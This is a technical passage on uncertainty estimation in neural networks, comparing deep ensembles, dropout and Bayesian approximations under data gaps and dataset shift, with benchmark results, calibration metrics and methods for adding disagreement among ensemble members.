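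Their criticisms of the mean-field theorem are more persuasive. The theorem covers only certain lines, and its bound for a general point adds up the variances at every corner of a surrounding box. A box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, so the bound allows a great deal of uncertainty inside the box. But this criticism does not apply to one-layer dropout, whose variance is convex along every line in any number of dimensions. The dropout theorem is less useful for images because a new photograph rarely lies exactly between two training photographs.

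The two groups mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about which networks matter. For small regression problems, the evidence favours Foong and colleagues, who compared fitted networks with a trustworthy reference and found them too confident. For large classifiers, accuracy on ordinary test images can't show which group is right, and a reference posterior is very hard to compute. An engineer who relies on depth to provide uncertainty between clusters should therefore measure that uncertainty.

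### Deep ensembles in the gap

Convexity does not limit a deep ensemble, because each member has its own weights and can bend in its own places. The tent example shows how members could disagree between the clusters if they all had the same three hidden units and training changed only the output weights. The tent is zero at both clusters, so the data don't determine its height. As in the linear model with undetermined directions, gradient descent leaves the combination of output weights that sets this height at its random starting value. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ₀ and the members fit the data exactly, their predictions have standard deviation 0 at the clusters and σ₀/√6 ≈ 0.41σ₀ at x = 0.

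An ensemble can therefore show the pattern that one-layer dropout cannot, although how much its members disagree again depends on the initialization scale and weight decay. Dern and colleagues found that the variance of ensembles of random ReLU features had the wrong shape, which is another reason for caution.

There is little direct evidence on deep ensembles, because the gap experiments above tested Laplace approximations, mean-field inference and dropout, but not ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty quality, but they graded methods on calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and a method can do well on both without becoming uncertain in a gap. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on digits and tested them on letters. Entropy on the letters rose faster with more ensemble members than with more dropout passes, but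 letters do not necessarily lie in the gaps between clusters of digits.

One badly trained member can also make an ensemble look more sensitive to gaps than it is. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, nine of the ten networks had test errors close to 2.5%, while the tenth had 6.69%. The researchers kept it because they considered occasional failures part of how ensembles express uncertainty. A tester should compute the spread with and without such a member, because its disagreement may have nothing to do with missing data.

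### Less data, less disagreement

A gap is one form of missing data, and a small training set is another. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks, and dropout networks with a drop rate of 0.5, on different amounts of MNIST and CIFAR-10 data. They also varied the width of each network's two hidden layers. They expected mutual information to rise with width and fall with more data.

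On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew wider. On CIFAR-10, wide networks trained on very few images had low mutual information, where Fellaji and Pennerath expected a peak. The effect also appeared in a more complex architecture, an ensemble of ten residual networks, where mutual information increased with the number of training images up to about a thousand and then began to fall.

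This also affected the detection of unfamiliar images. When the CIFAR-10 models had to distinguish CIFAR-10 test photographs from images of house numbers, the AUROC fell below 50% for wide networks trained on little data. It also fell below 50% for narrow networks trained on a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Wide networks trained on a lot of data detected the house numbers well.

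The cause is still unknown. Kirsch, who reports first seeing the effect in 2021, attributes the part of it that comes from network width to averaging inside each network. The training schedule may also contribute. Fellaji and Pennerath used a fixed number of passes through the data, so networks with the smallest training sets received the fewest updates. Ensemble members that have barely trained may all make similar, low-confidence predictions, which would make mutual information low even though predictive entropy is high.

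The study varied the amount of data everywhere and did not create a gap between clusters. But it shows that removing data can lower disagreement, even where data remain, so a gap test needs to control for training set size.

### The held-out-cluster test

The simplest way to create a realistic gap is to remove data that the engineer already has:

1. Find a group of examples that lies between others. Either sort by one feature and take the middle third, or cluster the data and choose a cluster with neighbours on opposite sides.
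2. Remove the whole group before any training or tuning. Set aside some of the remaining examples near the edges of the gap as a second test set.
3. Retrain every member from scratch on what is left, with the architecture, width, drop rate and schedule intended for use.
4. Compute the uncertainty score and the error on the removed group and on the edge examples. Use the standard deviation for regression, and both mutual information and confidence for classification.
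5. As a control, put the group back, remove the same number of examples at random and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Repeat the whole test with other groups and other random seeds.

Retraining is essential, because a network already trained on the middle group has no gap there. The same is true if any pretrained layers were trained on that group. The control measures the method's uncertainty about the same examples when the training set is equally small but has no gap.

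Unlike scaled noise, the removed examples have correct labels, so the tester can compute the growth ratio. Here, that is the increase in uncertainty from the edges to the gap relative to the increase in error. If neither uncertainty nor error rises, as probably happened on the "power" dataset, the test is uninformative and the tester should choose another group.

For regression on small datasets, a Gaussian process is a useful reference. If it also stays confident in the gap, removing the group may not have created much of a gap. This is more likely when the tester sorts the data by a single feature, because the removed examples may still be close to the training data in other features. The naval data suited the test partly because most of their variation lies along one direction.

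Five members give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the true standard deviation is the same in the gap and at the edge, and members' deviations at the two points are independent and Gaussian, the ratio of the two estimates will still exceed 2.5 about one time in twenty. With 20 members, that threshold falls to about 1.5. Testing more points does not fully solve this, so it is better to train additional members for the test even if the final system will use only five.

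## What the benchmarks under dataset shift show

Most benchmarks of uncertainty test networks on ordinary changes in the data rather than on inputs scaled without limit. The test set might contain blurred photographs, scans from another country or images of new classes. Researchers call such differences between training and test inputs dataset shift.

Results on these benchmarks can be evidence that a method predicts the right class more often, that its confidence matches its accuracy more closely, or that its uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A method can improve on any one of these without improving on the others.

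### Unfamiliar classes

In the paper that introduced deep ensembles, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested networks on classes absent from training. Besides the experiment with digits and letters, they trained networks on SVHN house numbers and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs. Monte Carlo dropout was overconfident, while the ensemble was more uncertain. They also trained ensembles on only the dogs in ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on the other classes. Uncertainty on those classes rose as they added networks to the ensemble. They did not run dropout on ImageNet, to save computation.

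In the experiment with letters, dropout's entropy stayed close to zero for some letters, so the network classified them as digits with near certainty. The drop rate was only 0.1, and by the earlier calculation the masks tend to agree almost completely at that rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.5, but it performed worse on digits. A rate of 0.1 may therefore have been too low for letters, even though it worked better on digits.

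They then mixed digits with letters and measured accuracy only on images classified with confidence above a threshold, counting any prediction on a letter as an error. For example, if 9,000 correctly classified digits and 3,000 letters pass the threshold, accuracy is 75%. At high thresholds the ensemble was much more accurate than dropout. But this measure combines detection of letters with accuracy on digits, and the ensemble was also better at classifying digits.

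On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with an ensemble of five, but only to 18.7% with ten. The test images came from classes seen in training, so this improvement in accuracy doesn't show whether ensembles are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its predictions at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

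ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 predictions at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and a classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. If half of all scans show a disease, a classifier that ignores the scan and always predicts a 50% chance of disease has an ECE of zero. The Brier score avoids this problem by adding up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct one-hot answer. It ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for complete certainty in a wrong class. The score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so an improvement could come from either or both.

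### Ovadia and colleagues' comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a much broader comparison, using six kinds of data:

| Training data | Network | Shifted inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Small convolutional network | Rotated or translated digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20-layer residual network | 16 corruptions at 5 severities | SVHN house numbers |
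| ImageNet photographs | 50-layer residual network | 16 corruptions at 5 severities | None |
| Messages from ten newsgroups | Recurrent network (LSTM) | Messages from ten other newsgroups | Text from a general collection |
| Criteo advertising clicks | Fully connected network | Randomly replaced categories | None |
| DNA from ten classes of bacteria | Convolutional network | None | DNA from 60 other classes |

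The corruptions, which included blur and noise, each had five severities, giving 80 altered versions of a test set. Ovadia and colleagues compared a single network, the same network after temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout throughout the network, and dropout before the last layer only. They also tested mean-field variational inference on all layers and on the last layer only. On photographs, each dropout prediction was the average of 128 passes.

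The table shows results over the 80 altered versions. The upper quartile is the value that the worst quarter of them exceeded. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
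| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

The ensemble's advantage was greatest on severe corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the upper quartile of its calibration error was 0.110, compared with 0.288 for a single network. On the mildest quarter of corruptions, it had no advantage over dropout or temperature scaling. Its lower quartile was 0.031, compared with 0.021 for dropout and 0.022 for temperature scaling. The ensemble was the most accurate method on corrupted photographs.

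Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the shift increased. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets, even the ensemble's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of at least 11 percentage points. Good calibration on clean test data did not predict good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling was among the best methods on clean and mildly corrupted photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply as the corruption became more severe. It gave the highest entropy on images of house numbers, although it cannot change a network's limiting confidence along a ray.

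Applying dropout only before the last layer barely improved calibration on CIFAR-10, and its predictions were less uncertain than those of full dropout on both shifted and unfamiliar inputs. In the newsgroup test it did worse than an ordinary network, with more confident errors. Adding passes hardly changed its Brier score, which is expected if nearly all masks already gave similar predictions. Restricting dropout to the last layer to save computation may therefore lose most of its benefit.

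Ovadia and colleagues recommend ensembles, and report that five members gave most of the improvement that much larger ensembles did. But some of their results depend on the task. Mean-field inference did best on shifted digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. Most methods confidently classified letters as digits. In the DNA test, which mixed familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, the ensemble did best, but its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

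### Accuracy and calibration can diverge

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout was consistently better than temperature scaling and last-layer methods on photographs. Their ImageNet figures support this for calibration but not for the Brier score. Dropout's median Brier score was 0.754, worse than a single network's 0.733, and both quartiles were also worse. Dropout's calibration error was lower, so its predictions probably distinguished right from wrong answers less well.

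The results differ on the advertising data, where the ensemble predicted better than a single network (median Brier score 0.366 against 0.385) but was not better calibrated by ECE (median 0.100 against 0.097). The calibration part of the Brier score, however, favoured the ensemble at most levels of shift. Dropout had the lowest ECE on these data, and its Brier score was better than the ensemble's when more than 60% of the categories were random.

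### Street scenes and retinal scans

Comparing ensembles with dropout also has to account for how many predictions each method averages. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, criticised earlier comparisons for fixing this number, and tested both methods across a range of values. They trained networks on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones. One task was to label each pixel, for example as road or pedestrian, and the other was to fill in missing depth measurements.

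They measured calibration and also how well uncertainty ranked predictions by their error. Ensembles gave consistently more reliable uncertainty than dropout on both tasks.

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested whether a network's uncertainty can be used to decide which patients a doctor should see. They trained networks on 35,126 retinal scans from the United States to detect signs of sight-threatening diabetic eye disease. They then tested them on another 42,670 scans from the United States and on 2,929 from India, which were taken with different equipment. The system referred the scans with the highest predictive entropy to a doctor and diagnosed the rest itself.

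Useful uncertainty estimates should lower the error rate on the scans the system keeps. The table gives error rates before referral and after referring 70% of scans. The ensembles had three members, and each dropout network used five passes.

| Method | US, all scans | US, 30% kept | India, all scans | India, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.4% | 3.5% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Dropout | 9.1% | 1.9% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
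| Deep ensemble | 9.7% | 2.1% | 12.5% | 9.9% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 8.4% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Mean-field inference | 14.3% | 4.1% | 15.9% | 7.3% |

Referral cut the ensemble's error rate by more than three quarters on American scans, but by only about a fifth on Indian scans. The single network had a slightly higher error rate on the Indian scans it was most confident about than on Indian scans as a whole. Mean-field inference had the highest error rate of these methods before referral in both countries, but the lowest on the Indian scans left after referral.

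Band and colleagues conclude more harshly that, under this shift, using most methods' uncertainty to refer patients was no better than referring them at random. They base this on the AUC, here the probability that a network assigns a higher probability of disease to a diseased eye than to a healthy one. The ensemble's AUC on Indian scans fell from 94.2% to 67.4% after referral, which shows that confident errors remained. But random referral would have left the ensemble's error rate at about 12.5%, so its uncertainty still had some value.

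Before referral, the networks' AUC was higher in India than in the United States, so an engineer who looked only at that figure would conclude that the shift was harmless. In a separate test, Band and colleagues trained networks on scans with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases, and referral worked as intended. Dropout made no errors once it had referred about half of the scans, while a single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to achieve this. A method's success under one shift is weak evidence that it will succeed under another.

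### Benchmarks for detection

Calibration benchmarks and detection benchmarks can require opposite behaviour. If blur makes a network less accurate on photographs of dogs, the network should become less confident. But a detector meant to find new classes should still accept those photographs, because dogs are not a new class.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds this conflict into a benchmark of detection methods. In the standard version, a detector must separate images of familiar classes from images of other classes. A harder version adds altered images of the familiar classes, which the detector should accept. Zhang and colleagues found the harder version a significant challenge for all current approaches. An ensemble whose entropy rises on every corrupted image could do well in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison but reject too many images in the harder version.

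One benchmark study tested nearly 40 methods and combinations on ImageNet and found that none was best on every dataset. It used separate sets of unfamiliar images for tuning and testing, since some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the test images. Anyone claiming that ensembles or dropout beat simpler detectors therefore needs to name the datasets and the tuning rules.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles highest overall, but they also place several methods that need only one pass through a single network in the top tier for detection. The ratings are qualitative, and one of these methods, Mukhoti and colleagues' density method, did worst on Mucsányi and colleagues' corrupted photographs. On the current evidence, an ensemble is a sensible default for accuracy and calibration. If a system only needs to detect unfamiliar inputs, a single-pass method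 may do as well with less computation.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accept that an ensemble outperforms its own members. Their question is whether it offers anything that a larger single network could not. They first split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. If the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 − Σₖ pₖ², then

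uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement

where disagreement is the class variance summed over classes.

Abe and colleagues found that ensembles of five networks disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But the difference almost disappeared when they compared images on which the members were equally unsure on average. This held for ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Disagreement rose because the members were individually less certain, and a single network can also express that kind of uncertainty.

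The second experiment concerned accuracy. An ensemble's Brier score is lower than the average of its members' scores by exactly the amount of their disagreement, so disagreement does improve predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble gives it 0.7 and scores 0.18, and the difference of 0.08 is the members' disagreement.

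In an experiment that Dern and colleagues cite, Abe and colleagues then checked whether a larger network improves the same predictions as an ensemble does. An ensemble of four residual networks and a single wider network had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much each approach improved on one small network. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new images, about what the researchers would expect from two equally good ensembles.

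Abe and colleagues' third experiment used the established pattern that a network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. If a one-point gain on familiar images usually brings a two-point gain on shifted images, an ensemble with those same gains is no more robust than its accuracy on familiar images predicts. They compared ensembles with 137 single networks on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks, as did Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles that mixed different designs. The result also held for the Brier score and log-likelihood.

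These experiments cover less than the paper's title suggests. All the shifted images belonged to the original classes, so the results concern accuracy and calibration under moderate shift, not the detection of new classes. Abe and colleagues found too little correlation between ECE on familiar and shifted images to make the comparison, so they used a related measure based on squared errors. Their conclusion about calibration therefore does not directly contradict the ECE results of Ovadia and colleagues.

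One earlier result seems to conflict with that of Abe and colleagues. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or severe corruption. But doubling the filters gives most layers only about four times as many weights, while an ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many. More importantly, Abe and colleagues compare networks that perform equally well on familiar images. If the wider network was no better on those images, we would expect from their trend that it would be no better under shift either. Together, the two results suggest that a larger network can replace an ensemble only if the extra size improves its performance on familiar images.

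Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network is not always easy to train, and they still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions. The choice between the two then depends mainly on the available computation. They warn against treating disagreement among an ensemble's members as a dependable measure of missing knowledge.

Later work offers partial replies. Jain and Bates find that training randomness has a larger effect than resampling the data, which supports using ensembles to estimate epistemic uncertainty but does not show whether a larger network would do as well. Abe and colleagues also argue that ensemble members are not true samples from a Bayesian posterior, because exact inference gives more disagreement on shifted data even after allowing for label noise. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends a Bayesian reading in which ensembles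 average exactly over a posterior, with a prior chosen using the data. This reading changes the interpretation of the average but not the predictions, so it cannot add disagreement where the members agree.

### When averaging worsens calibration

Averaging the members' predictions usually lowers confidence, which improves calibration only if the members were overconfident. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2021) trained networks with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Training on blended labels discourages confident predictions, so the individual networks tended to be underconfident, and averaging their predictions made the ensemble even more underconfident.

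The effect also appeared with dropout. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with mixup, single dropout models had an ECE of 6.55% on average, and averaging twenty of them raised it to 7.59%. On CIFAR-100, the ECE rose from 4.92% to 9.05%. Averaging may also explain why Ovadia and colleagues' ensemble had a higher ECE than dropout on the mildest corruptions, although their ECE figures do not show whether the ensemble was underconfident.

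Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' probabilities, then calibrating the average with a single fitted temperature τ. This means raising each averaged probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With small training sets, this method roughly halved the ensemble's ECE on several benchmarks. Calibrating each member before averaging works less well, because averaging then lowers confidence again. Rahaman and Thiery also mention CAMixup, a modified form of mixup, as a promising later solution.

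A temperature τ fitted after averaging changes the ensemble's limiting confidence along a ray in the same way as a power mean of order τ, whereas temperatures applied to each member leave it unchanged. An underconfident ensemble needs a τ below 1, which raises the limit whenever the members' votes split unevenly. Correcting underconfidence on familiar data can therefore make the ensemble more overconfident on very distant inputs.

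Rahaman and Thiery also sorted CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from a training set of 1,000 images, measured using features learned without labels. Predictions had higher entropy on more distant images, but accuracy fell faster than confidence, so overconfidence increased. Rising entropy therefore doesn't show that an ensemble is uncertain enough.

### What a bounded test says about the limit

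The shifts in these benchmarks stay well short of the outer linear regions, or at least there is no evidence that they reach them. Corrupted photographs still have pixel values between 0 and 1. Blur reduces contrast, so it usually brings an image closer to the average image. Zhang and colleagues' "far" images are ordinary pictures of digits, textures and scenery. The advertising data include 13 numerical features that could take extreme values, but Ovadia and colleagues changed only the categorical features.

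The right level of confidence also differs between corrupted photographs and scaled noise. If an ensemble classifies about 60% of corrupted photographs correctly, 60% confidence is calibrated for them. The same confidence would be far too high on scaled noise, where a uniform prediction over ten classes would give each class 10%.

For images, a simple construction proves that no benchmark score can determine the limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so their sum S is at most 3,072. Add one hidden unit to each member of an ensemble:

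h = max(0, S − 3,072)

This unit is off for every possible image, so it changes no prediction on any CIFAR-10 benchmark. Along a ray of scaled noise, S eventually exceeds 3,072 and h grows without limit. If h feeds into the same class's logit in all five members, with a large enough weight, they all predict that class and the ensemble's confidence tends to 1. If h feeds into a different class's logit in each member, the confidence tends to 0.2. Both ensembles have the same benchmark scores for accuracy, calibration and detection. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly such a unit, but having one would not worsen any of these scores.

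The same distinction limits Abe and colleagues' argument. A larger ReLU network can match an ensemble on all their tests, but its confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, while the ensemble's confidence tends to the share of members that vote for the most popular class. Their finding about disagreement may not hold far along these rays. If the votes split four to one, the members' own uncertainty tends to zero while their disagreement tends to 0.32. On familiar images where all members are nearly certain, disagreement should usually be close to zero, because confident errors are rare.

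An ensemble that fails far from its training data, with all its members predicting the same class for scaled noise, can still be better calibrated than a single network under moderate shift, such as on blurred photographs. Gains under moderate shift also do not imply that an ensemble will be uncertain far from the data. In the intensive-care test, ordinary ensembles were more certain about patients with enormously scaled features than about real patients.

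## Ways to add disagreement or spread

If all the members of an ensemble predict the same class on a far input, no way of averaging their probabilities helps, so the engineer has to change the members. One option is to train them to extrapolate differently, so that they predict different classes on far inputs. Another is to replace each member with a distribution over similar networks, so that even the networks within a single member can disagree.

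### Anchored ensembles

Ordinary weight decay pulls all members towards zero, which removes their disagreement about weights that the data don't determine. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed pulling each member towards its own random point instead:

1. Choose a Gaussian prior for the weights, for example with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.
2. For each member, draw a full set of weights from the prior. This is the member's anchor, which stays fixed.
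3. Train the member from its own random starting weights, minimising cross-entropy + (1/N) Σᵢ (θᵢ − anchorᵢ)² / (2τ²), where N is the number of examples.
4. Average the members' probabilities as usual.

In the earlier linear model, where all training inputs lie on the first axis, the data don't affect the second weight, so it converges to its anchor. The vote share along the ray through (3, 4) is Φ(3/(4τ)), or 0.77 for τ = 1, however long training lasts.

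Pearce and colleagues proved that, if the prior and likelihood are Gaussian in the weights, the spread of such undetermined weights exactly matches the Bayesian posterior. For weights that the data partly determine, the spread is generally too small. Suppose a weight has prior variance 1 and correct posterior variance 0.25. Anchoring gives it a variance of 0.25², or about 0.06. If its mean is 1 and its sign decides the class along some ray, the vote share is 0.99997 instead of 0.977. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would correct this, but the right width depends on how strongly the data constrain each weight, and this is rarely known for a neural network.

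Pearce and colleagues report that anchored ensembles did better than standard ones in their experiments. The most relevant evidence for far inputs is the intensive-care test, where the anchored ensemble detected the scaled features and the ordinary one did not, though the anchored ensemble predicted deaths slightly less well. Anchoring adds almost no computation, and the anchors need storage only during training. However, it keeps random weights on inputs that never vary in training, so it may lose accuracy on corrupted images, as Izmailov and colleagues' Bayesian averages did.

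### Fixed random prior functions

Osband and colleagues add the randomness to each member's output instead of its weight penalty. Each member consists of a trainable network f and a second network p, whose random weights never change:

1. Draw the random network p and freeze it.
2. Make a noisy copy of the training data, by adding noise to the targets or by resampling the examples.
3. Train f so that the sum f + p fits this copy.
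4. Use f + p for predictions.

For a classifier, it is natural to add the two networks' logits before the softmax. The sum of two ReLU networks is a ReLU network, so confidence still tends to a vote share. In the linear model, training makes f cancel p in the directions that the data determine. In the other directions, weight decay shrinks f to zero and leaves p unchanged, so multiplying p by a constant controls the disagreement. If p starts with a standard deviation of 1, multiplying it by 3 lowers the vote share along (3, 4) from 0.77 to 0.60.

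There is no such guarantee for a deep network. If f learns to cancel p near the data, it may also cancel p farther away, and the members would then agree there despite their different prior functions.

Osband and colleagues proved that in linear regression with Gaussian noise, each member is an exact sample from the posterior. The noise added to the training targets provides the variance that anchoring alone leaves out. In the one-weight example, the random prior contributes 0.06 and the noisy targets contribute 0.19, for the correct total of 0.25. Classification has no equally simple noise to add. The examples can be resampled, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse.

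Osband and colleagues tested prior functions in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. If the program has never received a reward, the members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in situations the program has never tried. Prior functions keep those predictions different, which encourages exploration. In these tasks, ensembles with prior functions did significantly better than ensembles without priors, and better than ensembles whose weights were pulled towards a random draw, as in anchoring. Osband and colleagues suggest that prior beliefs are easier to express about a few outputs than about a huge number of weights.

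A frozen network as large as the trainable one roughly doubles the computation for each prediction. During training it adds only a forward pass, because its weights need no gradients.

### Repulsion between members

Anchors and prior functions give each member its own random influence, but the members still train independently. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train them together and push similar members apart. A kernel measures the similarity of two members' weights:

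k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / ℓ)

At each step, member i moves to make its weights more probable given the data and the prior, and also moves away from the other members:

change in wᵢ ∝ ∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

With this repulsion term, the members approximate the true posterior better as their number grows. D'Angelo and Fortuin also say that two members can never take the same weights, but this depends on the kernel width ℓ. Suppose there are two members and one weight that the data don't determine, with a standard Gaussian prior. By symmetry, the members sit at −a and a. The prior pulls each inwards with force a, and the repulsion pushes it outwards with force (4a/ℓ) · k/(1 + k), where k is the kernel's value for the two members. For ℓ = 1, the forces balance at a = 0.52, about half the prior's standard deviation. For ℓ = 2 or more, the pull is stronger than the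 push at every distance, so both members converge to zero.

Networks with different weights can also compute the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin propose a version of repulsion that compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. In a one-dimensional regression, this version came closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the near-exact Bayesian reference. Standard ensembles and weight-space repulsion both showed too little uncertainty, especially in the gap between clusters. This is direct evidence, though from only one small problem, that ordinary ensembles can fail the gap test even though convexity does not limit them.

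Repulsion that compares members' outputs on training inputs may not change their votes far from the data. The hidden unit max(0, S − 3,072) from the benchmark example is zero for every possible image, so this repulsion would never affect the unit's outgoing weights. If those weights made all the members vote for the same class, the vote would stay unanimous. Repulsion between weights does act on them, but some of it is wasted on separating networks that compute the same function.

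*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) notes that researchers have also applied repulsion to hidden features and to the gradients of the output with respect to the input. Input gradients are the most relevant along a ray, because the gradient in the outer linear region determines each logit's slope. But the method would have to compare gradients at far inputs to influence the vote directly.

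Physicists already use repulsive ensembles. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) cites applications to particle collisions, detector calibration and cosmology, and explains that the repulsion is meant to keep members from collapsing to similar functions. The main practical drawback is that members can no longer train separately. At each step, a five-member ensemble has ten pairs to compare, and members on different machines have to exchange weights or predictions.

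### Training members to disagree on chosen inputs

An engineer who can collect or generate unfamiliar inputs can train ensemble members to disagree on them. Tifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, use an unlabelled collection that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They give the whole collection one arbitrary label, different for each member, and train each member on it together with the correctly labelled data. They stop training before the members learn the arbitrary labels on familiar inputs, where the correctly labelled examples counteract those labels. They report better detection of new classes than earlier methods that also use unlabelled data.

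Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train members one after another. For two classes, let p and q be the probabilities that an existing member and a new one give to class 1. The new member minimises its usual loss on the labelled data, plus a multiple of

−ln( p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q )

on the unlabelled inputs. The expression in brackets is the probability that labels drawn from the two predictions differ. The penalty is 3.92 if both members give class 1 a probability of 0.99, and only 0.02 if one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01.

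This approach can affect the limiting vote share more directly than the others. Suppose five members learn to assign five different classes to an input that is already in every member's outer linear region, and each member's winning class also has the largest slope along the ray from the origin through that input. The vote share then stays at 0.2 however far the input is scaled up. By contrast, if a single ReLU network is trained to be uncertain on noise, its confidence still tends to 1 as the input is scaled up.

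It is hard to train members to disagree in enough directions. Their votes are constant within a cone, so disagreement at one point extends to the whole cone, but the training inputs may reach only a few of the many cones in a space with thousands of dimensions. Scaled uniform noise reaches especially few, so a method trained to disagree on it should be tested on Gaussian directions in the scaling test. Otherwise, the test will only check what the members have memorised.

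### When diversity costs accuracy

Forcing members to disagree can make the ensemble less accurate. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) added terms to the training loss that either encouraged or discouraged disagreement. Encouraging it helped ensembles of small networks but tended to harm ensembles of large ones, which were often not harmed by discouraging it.

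More disagreement improves an ensemble's Brier score only if the disagreement increases by more than the members' average score worsens. Suppose there are two classes, and five members each give the correct one a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's score is 0.0002. If one member changes its probability to 0.01, the disagreement increases by 0.31, but the members' average score worsens by 0.39, so the ensemble's score worsens from 0.0002 to 0.085. When members are already right and nearly certain, they can disagree substantially only if some of them become wrong.

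This objection is strongest for methods that create disagreement on familiar inputs, such as function-space repulsion on training batches and methods that use unlabelled collections containing many familiar images. It applies much less to disagreement on scaled noise, which has no correct class. Because disagreement can spread from the chosen inputs to ordinary ones, the engineer should check accuracy on familiar data and on mild corruptions after any of these changes.

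### A Gaussian around one network

Spread around a single trained network can also split the vote. With two classes and a Gaussian slope of the logit gap, the earlier vote-share calculation gives a limiting confidence of Φ(|m|/s), where m is the mean slope and s its standard deviation. At a finite scale α, ignoring constants, the prediction is the average of the logistic function over a Gaussian with mean αm and standard deviation αs, which has no exact formula. Replacing the logistic function with a Gaussian cumulative distribution of similar shape, known as the probit approximation, gives

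confidence ≈ Φ( α|m| / √(8/π + α²s²) )

The term 8/π, about 2.5, comes from the logistic function's gradual rise from 0 to 1. It matters near the data, but as α grows, α²s² becomes much larger and the factors of α cancel, leaving the vote-share limit.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved a bound for a Gaussian over the weights of all layers, using a linear approximation of the network's dependence on its weights. Let u be the vector of slopes in the outer linear region, so that the logit gap grows like αu·x. Let J contain the derivatives of u with respect to the weights. As α tends to infinity,

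limiting confidence ≤ σ( ‖u‖ / ( s_min(J) · √(π/8 · λ_min(Σ)) ) )

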